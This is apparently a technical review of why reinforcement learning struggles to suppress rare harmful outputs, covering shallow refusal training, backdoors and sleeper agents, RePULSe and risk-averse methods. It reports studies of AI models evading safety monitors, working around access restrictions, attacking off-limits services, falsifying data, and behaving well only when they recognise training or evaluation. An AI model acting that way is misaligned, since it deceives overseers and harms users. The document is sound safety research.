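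Safety training seems to work largely by changing the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, that rate dropped to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. The chat and base models also differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less for later ones.

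The later tokens keep their old probabilities because their expected gradient shrinks toward zero as the opening "Sure" becomes rare. That gradient includes the probability of producing "Sure" as a factor. Qi and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once the model reliably refuses, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

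*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason. It analyses supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the base model gives the next token of an answer a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε). A base model can already continue a refusal after "I cannot", so it has little left to learn beyond the opening. Policy gradients also contain this gradient as a factor. The assumption of near certainty is too strong for real text. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions, which Lyu and colleagues describe as support only for a softer version of their assumption.

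The chat models in the 2024 experiments are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that such training makes refusals more probable without removing the ability to produce harmful content, though it argues this rather than measuring it. Consistent with this conclusion, Qi and colleagues found that six gradient steps of supervised training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 87.9%.

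A shared opening can also suppress too much. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), the researchers started every reply of a Llama-3.1-8B agent with "I can't". The agent then refused all the harmful tasks in one web-browsing benchmark, but also refused many harmless tasks in two others.

### Penalties that hold back good answers

A penalty spreads to good outputs when they resemble the penalised one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made one GRPO update, recorded how much the log-probability of the right answers changed, and reset the model. They then repeated the test without penalties, so that each update used only the right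 answers.

With ordinary GRPO, the right answers to many questions gained little probability, and some became less probable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this happened on a large share of the questions. Without penalties for wrong answers, the gains were much larger, often several times as large on the questions whose right answers had gained least. The wrong answers to those questions were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, and GRPO penalises their correct steps too.

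In their theorem, the effect depends on inner products between hidden embeddings, the vectors from which the network computes its logits. Penalising a token holds back a right answer more if the token's embedding resembles those in the right answer and the model's prediction errors at the two positions are also similar. Deng and colleagues turned this into a score and ranked questions by it. For the DeepSeek model, the ten highest-scoring questions out of 57 included five of the ten whose right answers had gained least, whereas a random ranking would include 1.75 on average. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) had already found the same dependence on embeddings in DPO.

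Removing all penalties lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8, whereas reducing the penalty only on tokens with a high score raised it from 41.1 to 41.9. A model with 3 billion parameters improved the most, from 33.9 to 36.3, but nearly all of that gain came from one small contest set on which it apparently solved five more problems. The single-update measurements are stronger evidence than these benchmark results.

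This suggests that in safety training, harmful answers that share most of their content with legitimate ones are the hardest to suppress without also suppressing the legitimate ones. These harmful answers have a high c_mixed in the formula above. For instance, penalising dangerous advice about medicines may also make good advice about them less likely.

### Behaviour tied to a cue that training lacks

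Sometimes a model behaves badly only when the prompt contains a particular cue. If no training prompt contains the cue, sampling produces no bad outputs, so any suppression must carry over from other prompts. Researchers study this by planting a backdoor, a bad behaviour tied to a trigger they choose. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Some of its planted behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

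Huang and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor also removes another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that can call software tools, to take a harmful action such as deleting files or transferring money when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style. Acting as a defender who didn't know this trigger, they then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger appeared.

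In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original one. In others, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger now set off the new harmful action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original harmful action occurred less than 5% of the time afterwards.

So suppression can work on a trigger that the defender's training examples did not include. But those examples contained a different trigger, and the same team built both backdoors with the same kind of data, which probably made them more similar inside the network than two unrelated faults would be. The training was also supervised, so the defender did not have to wait for the model to produce a harmful action. Even then, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers after the harmful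 action stopped.

Training on ordinary good examples seems to do less. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o models to write insecure code, which also makes a model give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of hostile or dangerous answers fell close to zero on the standard test questions, but it was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when an added instruction asked the model to format its answer as Python code. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

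The gap was much wider when they mixed the two kinds of data. With 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when the questions included the Python instruction. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if the dish contained fish. The model gave bad answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

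Good examples can even strengthen the link between a cue and bad behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor on its own, but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show which feature of the prompt goes with the bad behaviour. Rewarding good answers on ordinary prompts could conceivably have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, but these experiments used supervised training.

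In a test closer to on-policy training, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Given the same instruction afterwards, the model answered 11.6% of unrelated questions badly, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Instructions that resembled the original, or asked for the opposite, had no such effect after training on the model's own answers. Using its own answers therefore made the problem smaller and narrower for GPT-4.1. In a similar test, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

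### When training itself is the cue

The cue can be anything that distinguishes training from real use, such as artificial file names, unusually tidy tasks or the absence of a real user. Suppose a model never produces a bad output on training prompts but does so on 10% of real ones. The grader then has nothing to penalise, so sampling larger groups or training for more steps doesn't help. The average training reward is the same as for a model that behaves well everywhere.

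This requires only a statistical link between the cue and the behaviour, as with the fish recipes, and the model doesn't need a plan. A model that recognises training and behaves well to avoid being changed would produce the same samples.

If the model distinguishes training from real use imperfectly, training gets a few bad samples. Suppose the model mistakes one training prompt in 1,000 for real use and then behaves badly 10% of the time. Then one training sample in 10,000 is bad. Penalties can make such samples rarer by weakening the bad behaviour or by sharpening the model's distinction between training and use. Halving the 10% and halving the one in 1,000 increase reward equally, but only the first helps users. Huang and colleagues report a similar finding from *Sleeper Agents*, that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

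### Failure rates on unfamiliar tasks

The most recent figures for a leading model come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several situations that test how far good behaviour generalises:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a safety monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
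| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had ended. The hacking test is the most relevant to whether suppression carries over to new situations. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but the company did not build training tasks to target this test. Penalties would be hard to credit for the drop from 55.4% to zero if they affected only the situations in which they occurred.

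However, the table compares different models, not one model before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI also changed other parts of training, including the pretraining data, so penalties may explain only part of the improvement. Progress was also uneven. Astra still worked around 19% of the warnings, and in the replayed coding tasks it searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

The last row is based on 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would include about 630 serious cases.

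A small change in the prompt can greatly change the failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Training that sampled only the more explicit instructions would have produced few failures to penalise.

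Some of these rates may also be low because the models recognised that they were being tested. Apollo Research, which ran the data-label test, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When all tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness are excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, but the models may have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without writing it down.

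Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. According to the institute, models from other developers did so in earlier security incidents, wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated and then acting outside their permitted scope. A model that behaves badly only when it treats a situation as simulated can still do real damage.

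## Can harsher penalties or harder prompts keep the signal alive?

Some remedies still sample every training output from the model being trained. Developers can give each bad output more weight, sample more outputs, or choose prompts on which the model fails more often. Only the choice of prompts changes the proportion of sampled outputs that are bad.

### Larger penalties

Multiplying the reward gap Δ by a factor C makes the log-odds u fall C times as fast, at a rate of 2CΔp(1 − p). But each tenfold reduction in p still takes ten times as long as the one before. To keep u falling at a constant rate, C has to grow in proportion to 1/p.

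The table uses Δ = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one output per step. At each level of p, C is set so that u falls by 0.0002 per draw on average, as it does at p = 1% without a multiplier. A tenfold reduction in p then takes 11,500 draws on average at every level.

| Bad probability | C | Fall in u from one bad sample | Standard deviation per draw | Bad outputs in 11,500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
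| 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 115 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 11.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.15 |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the standard deviation is a thousand times the average change. About 99% of runs with 11,500 draws would contain no bad output and leave p almost unchanged. In the remaining 1%, a single update would lower u by 200. The average over all runs therefore shows steady progress that no individual run makes.

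An update that large may do no harm in the two-outcome model, where all the lost probability goes to the one good output. In a real network, it would change the shared parameters ten thousand times as much as a normal penalty. Many training programs prevent such steps by limiting the length of the gradient, which would also cancel most of the multiplier. Any harmless answer that the grader wrongly marks as bad would get the same enormous penalty. Under GRPO, the multiplier has no effect on a lone failure in a group, because the normalisation cancels the reward gap.

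A moderate penalty multiplier helps. With C = 100, reducing the probability p of a bad output tenfold takes about one sampled bad output instead of 115. But no multiplier can reduce the average number of draws below 1/p, because training needs to sample at least one bad output.

Larger penalties can also make the model too cautious. Suppose a useful answer usually scores 1 but turns out bad 1% of the time and scores 0, while a refusal always scores 0.8. The useful answer averages 0.99, so training favours it. If a larger penalty widens the gap between the good and bad scores to more than 20, the average falls below 0.8 and training favours the refusal. That is the right choice if the bad outcome is harmful enough to justify the gap, but otherwise the model loses useful answers unnecessarily. Zhao and colleagues note that transforming rewards to punish low scores more heavily usually lowers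 average performance.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average reward with a measure of how bad outcomes can be. The most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. For α = 5% and 1,000 answers, CVaR is the average reward of the 50 lowest-scoring answers.

If q is the reward at the upper edge of that worst share, the standard estimate of the CVaR gradient from N outputs is

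(1 / (αN)) × sum of (r_i − q) ∇log π(y_i|x), over the outputs with r_i ≤ q

Outputs above q drop out of the sum, and each of the others is penalised in proportion to how far it falls below q. The factor 1/α compensates for how few outputs remain.

In the two-outcome model, this is the same as a larger penalty. If p is below α, the worst share contains all the bad outputs and some good ones, so with R as the good output's reward

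CVaR = R − Δp/α

The gradient is therefore 1/α times the ordinary one. Training on the worst 5% is equivalent to C = 20, and 1/p still grows at a constant rate. If p is above α, the worst share contains only bad outputs. A small change in p does not change CVaR, so the gradient is zero.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes both problems in simulated agents. The method trains only on the worst share of outcomes, α, which is typically 1% to 5%, so it discards 95% to 99% of its samples. A "tail barrier", as the paper calls it, occurs when every outcome in that share has the same reward. If 25% of outcomes have the lowest reward and α is 5%, the probability of escaping the barrier within a million steps of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million.

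The agent also can't learn from good outcomes that training discards. In one test, an agent earned 16 points for reaching a target in a maze. The short route passed through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard took away an average of 32 points. The short route had the higher average score, but the long route scored better in the worst 5% of episodes. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so training never reinforced that route.

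Greenberg and colleagues started with α = 100% and lowered it gradually, so that early training included the successes. They also learned which conditions led to the worst results, such as a high chance of meeting a guard, and sampled those conditions more often. An importance weight corrects for this oversampling, so that an episode whose conditions are sampled five times as often as normal counts a fifth as much. The agent learned the long route only when they made both changes.

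In a driving game, the agent followed a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The combined method cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. Sampling directly from the worst fraction α of episodes would provably reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times what it was. The gain is smaller in practice because the sampler only approximates that fraction.

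The method requires control over the conditions that cause failure. The guard is part of the maze, so the researchers could make it appear more often. When a language model answers a fixed prompt, there is no such external condition to control, because the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens.

### Risk-averse language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, using PPO but not the sampler. They started with full batches and gradually restricted each update to the lowest-reward outputs. Each batch mixes many prompts, so this selection favours prompts that tend to elicit bad text as well as outputs that are bad by chance.

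The tasks were to continue a film review positively and to continue toxic text without toxicity. The scores are average rewards on the worst test prompts, where higher is better:

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

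The gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the variation between three training runs. The first film-review result is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, and the last row comes from a single run. Risk-averse training also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 44.3 to 47.4.

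These results concern hard prompts and don't show how far the method reduces rare failures. On film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues compared settings with α between 20% and 40%. In the two-outcome model, these values multiply the penalty by at most 5.

Later work has mostly tried to waste fewer samples. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every outcome but lower any reward above a cap to the cap. They prove that with the right cap, the best policy under the capped rewards is also the best for CVaR, and their method beat the standard ones in several simulated environments. But for a rare failure, capping loses the factor 1/α. In the two-outcome model, the right cap is the good output's reward, so capping changes nothing and leaves the ordinary gradient.

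In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. They also replace the selection of the worst outputs with a learned threshold, which did better in most comparisons. On a harmlessness benchmark, the worst 20% of answers from a model with 70 million parameters scored an average of −2.8 before training, 5.6 after risk-averse training with α = 90%, and 8.5 with α = 10%. The adjustable model also reached 8.5 on this measure.

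Whether a lower α hurt broader performance depended on the task. On the harmlessness benchmark, the model trained with α = 10% did better than the one trained with α = 90%, even on the worst 80% of answers. On film reviews it did worse by that measure, scoring 0.79 against 0.89. No model was trained with α below 10%, so these results provide no evidence about failures that occur at a rate of one in a thousand or lower.

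### Extra weight for rare successes

The opposite problem, learning from rare good outputs, has a neater solution. For 0-or-1 rewards, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the logarithm of the success probability g instead of g itself, which multiplies the gradient of g by 1/g. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends this to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, takes the log probability that the reward exceeds a threshold and maximises the average over all thresholds, so the reward levels that the model rarely reaches get the most weight.

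With a group of N outputs, the weight is

(1 − (1 − g)^N) / g

which is at most N. For g = 0.01% and N = 16, it is about 16 instead of the 10,000 that the exact logarithm would give. To calculate the update, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold among the outputs that exceed it. A lone success therefore gets the whole unit, however rare it is.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on text mazes, starting from models that found a shortest path in as few as 0.01% of attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, TailRL learned from these poor starting points, but GRPO and RLOO did not do so reliably. At the 0.01% rate, only about one group in 600 would initially contain a shortest path. The reward also gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal, so TailRL could start by learning from partial successes, which were more common.

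Like the log-probability objectives discussed earlier, TailRL gives almost no extra weight to avoiding a failure that is already rare. The mirror-image objective would maximise −log p. In the two-outcome model, u would then fall at a rate of 2(1 − p) and p would fall exponentially, with each tenfold reduction taking only about 1.2 units of training time.

But that rate again requires exact gradients. With groups of N, the same finite-group weight applies, and u falls at a rate of about 2(1 − (1 − p)^N), which is twice the chance that a group contains a failure. For small p this is about 2Np. Since each group uses N draws, the rate per draw is again about 2p. This limit matters less for rare successes, because the first few make further successes more common, while each penalised failure makes the next one harder to find.

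The two objectives also behave differently as training succeeds. The weight on a success falls towards 1 as successes become common, and log g can't exceed zero, but −log p has no upper limit. Reducing p from one in a billion to one in ten billion would increase −log p as much as reducing p from 10% to 1%, so training could keep sacrificing useful behaviour to suppress an output that is already too rare to matter.

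Emphasising rare successes may even increase failures. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite programs to run faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, so its output was correct over 98% of the time but no faster. With TailRL, the model kept trying risky rewrites, and its average reward was almost three times as high, although more of its programs were wrong. The higher reward is worth the extra errors when a test suite can reject the wrong programs, but not when a single harmful output can do serious damage.

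### Larger groups and discarded groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, deals with groups that cause no update by sampling more prompts than it needs and discarding those whose outputs all get the same reward. Every group in the final batch then contains both good and bad outputs. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of draws from one prompt until both kinds have appeared:

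1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 for p = 50%, 100 for p = 1% and about a million for p = one in a million. If developers draw complete groups and discard the uniform ones, the cost per useful group is nearly the same:

| Bad probability | Groups of 16 with contrast | Draws per useful group of 16 | Draws per useful group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 108 | 277 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 | 1,133 |
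| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,008 | 10,128 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

Larger groups make contrast more likely, but they don't make bad outputs turn up any faster. Discarding uniform groups doesn't either. It keeps those groups from diluting the batch, which makes each update larger, but the model has already generated the discarded outputs. Published training curves can hide this extra sampling because they often show progress only against the number of updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a factor of five as an example of the extra sampling.

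Discarding may not improve even ordinary accuracy. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with and without discarding on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported average scores of 70.6 with it and 71.2 without.

Other methods try to avoid generating the useless groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts how often the model will succeed on each prompt and keeps the prompts of medium difficulty. *Selective Rollout* (2026) tries to detect a uniform group while the model is still generating it, then stops the generation early. Like Zhou and colleagues' weighting of questions, these methods save computing time when the aim is higher accuracy, but they could make rare failures harder to suppress. A predictor will probably classify a prompt with p = 0.1% as solved and skip it.

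Reusing stored outputs can also reduce the number of samples needed. The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) keeps earlier correct answers and inserts one when all the new answers to a prompt are wrong. Developers could instead insert an old failure into a group of good answers. That would supply a penalty immediately, but only for failures that the model has already produced. It might also keep penalising wordings that the model no longer uses, while other wordings of the same failure remain.

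### Harder prompts

If failures cluster on certain prompts, the most efficient remedy is to sample those prompts more often. If one prompt in a hundred produces all the failures, as in the earlier example, training only on those prompts yields a hundred times as many failures per sample as training on all prompts. Users already send these prompts, so penalizing the failures directly reduces failures in ordinary use. However, the prompts are difficult to find.

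Prompts on which the model almost never fails need a different approach. Adversarial prompts are designed, by hand or with an automated search, to make the model misbehave. According to Zhao and colleagues, adversarial training usually finds such prompts first, then samples the model's own answers to them and penalises the bad ones. The sampling problem disappears on these prompts because p is high, but developers also want the bad output to become rarer when nobody is attacking the model.

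The potential saving is large. Suppose a bad output has a probability of one in a million on an ordinary prompt and 10% on an adversarial one. Bringing the 10% down to 1% takes 47 units of training time and lowers u by 2.4 on the adversarial prompt. The effect on the ordinary prompt depends on how much of that fall carries back:

| Share of the fall in u that carries back | Bad probability on the ordinary prompt |
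|---|---|
| All | 0.09 in a million |
| Half | 0.30 in a million |
| A tenth | 0.79 in a million |
| None | 1 in a million |

Training directly on the ordinary prompt would need about 5 million units to match the first row. If developers then found new prompts on which p was again 10%, they could repeat the process with the same number of units. The total amount of training would then grow with the number of tenfold reductions instead of growing tenfold with each one. This excludes the search for prompts, which presumably takes more work as the model gets harder to attack.

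There is good reason to expect that penalising harmful outputs on adversarial prompts will also suppress some of them on ordinary prompts. The model normally opens with a refusal, which keeps it from producing the harmful content that training would penalise. An adversarial prompt gets the model past that refusal, so training can penalise the content itself. The model might use much of the same internal computation to produce that content on an ordinary prompt.

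However, the model can also earn a higher reward by recognising adversarial prompts. If these prompts share an unusual style, training may link refusal to that style and leave the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged. *Sleeper Agents* describes a similar risk with backdoor triggers.

Importance weights, which Greenberg and colleagues use to correct for oversampling, don't solve this problem. If an adversarial prompt is a thousand times as common in training as in ordinary use, its weight is one thousandth. The weights keep the training objective matched to ordinary use, but they also remove most of the extra suppression that oversampling provides. Without them, developers train on a different mix of prompts and have to rely on the suppression carrying over to ordinary use.

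In one encouraging result, Chaudhary and colleagues report that models trained increasingly on the worst cases did better than ordinarily trained models, both on the hardest prompts and across all prompts. But they measured average rewards, which are a poor measure of rare failures on easy prompts. Their training also began with full batches, so the easy prompts contributed directly to early training.

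Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts and measured bad outputs on new prompts from the same mixture. Most of those bad outputs could have come from the adversarial prompts, so an overall reduction doesn't show whether bad outputs became rarer on ordinary ones. A direct test would be to train a copy of a model only on adversarial prompts, then compare how often it and the original model produce bad outputs on ordinary prompts.

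## Can a second model supply the bad outputs that the first no longer samples?

A second model that still produces bad outputs on the original prompt can supply them, with no need for an adversarial prompt to make them common. Training can then penalise these outputs in the first model, however rarely that model would produce them itself. Zhao and colleagues presented such a method, RePULSe ("reducing the probability of undesirable low-reward sequences"), at NeurIPS in 2025.

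### Lowering log p instead of p

The bad probability p is the sum of π(y|x) over all bad outputs, so its gradient is

∇p = Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), summed over the bad outputs

Every term contains the output's own probability, which is why the gradient shrinks with p. Dividing by p removes this factor:

∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ (π(y|x) / p) ∇log π(y|x), summed over the bad outputs

Each ratio π(y|x)/p is the probability of a particular bad output y, given that the output is bad, so the ratios add up to 1. The gradient of log p is therefore the average of ∇log π over bad outputs alone, weighted by these ratios. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the same identity for successes.

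In the two-outcome model, lowering log p makes p fall exponentially, as the previous section showed. Each tenfold reduction takes about 1.15 units of training time.

RePULSe adds this term to ordinary training with a weight α. The table shows the training time per tenfold reduction for Δ = 1, with exact gradients:

| Reduction in p | Average reward alone | With log p added, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
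| 10% to 1% | 47 | 9.2 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 452 | 11.2 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,502 | 11.5 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 450,002 | 11.5 |

The policy's own samples provide almost no gradient against rare bad outputs, because nearly every group of samples lacks one. If one in a million outputs is bad and each group has 16 samples, a formula in *SERA* (2026), a paper on learning from rare successes, implies that the estimated gradient averages only 0.000015 times the true one.

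When a second model supplies the bad outputs, each tenfold reduction in p takes a fixed number of them, about 115 at full weight and a step size of 0.01. Ordinary training takes the same number of bad outputs, but it needs 45 million draws to find them as p falls from 0.001% to 0.0001%. A second model that always misbehaves supplies them in 115 draws.

### The combined gradient and its two targets

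RePULSe changes the parameters in the direction

E_policy[(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)] − α E_target[∇log π(y|x)]

The first term is REINFORCE on the policy's own outputs, with the RLOO baseline. The second lowers the log-probability of outputs from a target distribution that favours low rewards. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced the average reward too much, and smaller ones left more bad outputs.

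They consider two targets. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to":

threshold target ∝ π(y|x) if the reward is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

exponential target ∝ π(y|x) × e^(−βr(x, y))

Both contain the policy's probability. Among equally bad outputs, the target therefore gives more weight to those that the policy is most likely to produce, and it changes as the policy learns. In a limited test, targets based on the starting model did worse than targets based on the current one.

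With the threshold target, the second term is exactly α∇log p. The exponential target instead gives the gradient of log E[e^(−βr)], which weights worse outputs more heavily. With β = 5, an output with reward −7 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally probable one with reward −5. Most of the penalty would fall on the worse output until it was about 22,000 times rarer than the other.

In the two-outcome model, the odds of a bad output under the exponential target are e^(βΔ) times its odds under the policy, where Δ is the reward gap. Once p is far below e^(−βΔ), the target consists mostly of good outputs, and the 1/t law applies again. With β = 5, this threshold is about 0.7% for a gap of 1 and 2 × 10⁻²² for a gap of 10, which is too low to matter. The reward models in the larger experiments gave scores from about −7 to 7 and −10 to 10, so the gaps were probably large enough to make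 the threshold negligible.

Zhao and colleagues used the exponential target in their reported experiments because the threshold target did worse in preliminary tests. They suspect it did worse because it provides no signal when none of the sampled outputs falls below the threshold. The exponential target always distinguishes the worse outputs in a sample from the better ones.

### Importance weights

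Sampling from the target directly is generally infeasible, so a second language model, the proposal q, generates several outputs per prompt. An importance weight then corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target. For the exponential target, the calculation is

raw weight of output i = π(y_i|x) × e^(−βr_i) / q(y_i|x)

weight of output i = its raw weight / the sum of all raw weights for the prompt

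The second step makes the weights *self-normalised*. Suppose the proposal draws three short outputs, with β = 5 and a threshold of −5:

| Output | Probability under policy | Probability under proposal | Reward | Weight, threshold target | Weight, exponential target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 0.1 | −6 | 0.91 | 0.992 |
| B | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | −5.5 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | about 0 |

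Suppression avoids the 1/t law only because the weights are normalised. Under the threshold target, the raw weights of A and B are only 0.00001 and 0.000001, because the policy hardly ever produces them. Without normalisation, the weighted average would estimate ∇p, which is proportional to p. Sampling from a proposal would make the updates less noisy, but suppression would still follow the 1/t law.

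*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) deliberately lets the penalty on a bad output shrink as the output becomes less likely. It trains on stored outputs and multiplies each bad output's penalty by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when sampled, capped at 1. If the probability has fallen from 1% to one in a million, the penalty is a ten-thousandth of its original size. This keeps training stable, but it gives up the advantage of a fixed supply of bad outputs.

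Self-normalised weights always add up to 1, so if all the proposal's outputs for a prompt are harmless, the exponential target still puts the full penalty on the lowest-scoring of them. Some sample outputs in the RePULSe paper suggest that this can happen. For example, late in training, the larger of two proposals answered a question about clearing a drain with what began as a sensible guide. The REINFORCE term can partly offset this penalty because it reinforces good answers that the policy still samples.

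Normalising separately for each prompt also gives every prompt the same total penalty, whether the probability of a bad output is one in a billion or 10%. If most prompts are already safe, most of the penalty goes to failures that hardly ever happen.

### Teaching a model to misbehave in many ways

The proposal q can start as a copy of the policy, and it receives one update for each policy update. Zhao and colleagues train q to minimise KL(target | q), which is averaged over the target's outputs. Reinforcement learning more commonly uses KL(q | target), which is averaged over the proposal's outputs.

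A small example shows the difference. Suppose the target consists of two bad outputs with probability 0.5 each, and the proposal almost always produces the first:

| Proposal's probability for the second output | KL(q \| target) | KL(target \| q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The missing output barely affects KL(q | target), which never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. KL(target | q) grows without limit as the proposal's probability of producing that output approaches zero, which is why researchers call it mass-covering. A chatbot needs only one good way to answer a question, but a proposal should find as many kinds of bad output as possible. If the proposal misses outputs that make up a tenth of the bad probability, and training against the other outputs doesn't suppress them too, p can fall only about tenfold before nearly all the remaining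 bad outputs are ones the proposal misses.

The learning rule comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), an earlier paper in which Zhao and others sampled undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. The rule raises the log-probabilities of the tokens in highly weighted outputs and subtracts an average that works like a baseline. A version without the subtraction did about as well in a very small test but worse with larger models. When all the proposal's outputs for a prompt were the same, that version made the output even more probable, which could lock the proposal into producing it. With the subtraction, the two terms cancel in this case and the proposal doesn't change.

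However, the average over the target is estimated from the proposal's own samples. A kind of bad output that the proposal never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, so in practice the mass-covering objective can't correct the omission. The proposal therefore has an exploration problem similar to the one it is meant to solve.

### Outputs of two tokens

The first test was the DistilGPT2 experiment with the prompt "This man is a", in which PPO and RLOO stalled after a fast start. Calculating the exact probability of a bad output in this experiment takes about 50,000 evaluations of the model.

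RePULSe kept reducing the probability of bad outputs throughout training, and ended with a far lower probability than either standard method. All three methods had almost the same average reward, as expected when failures are rare.

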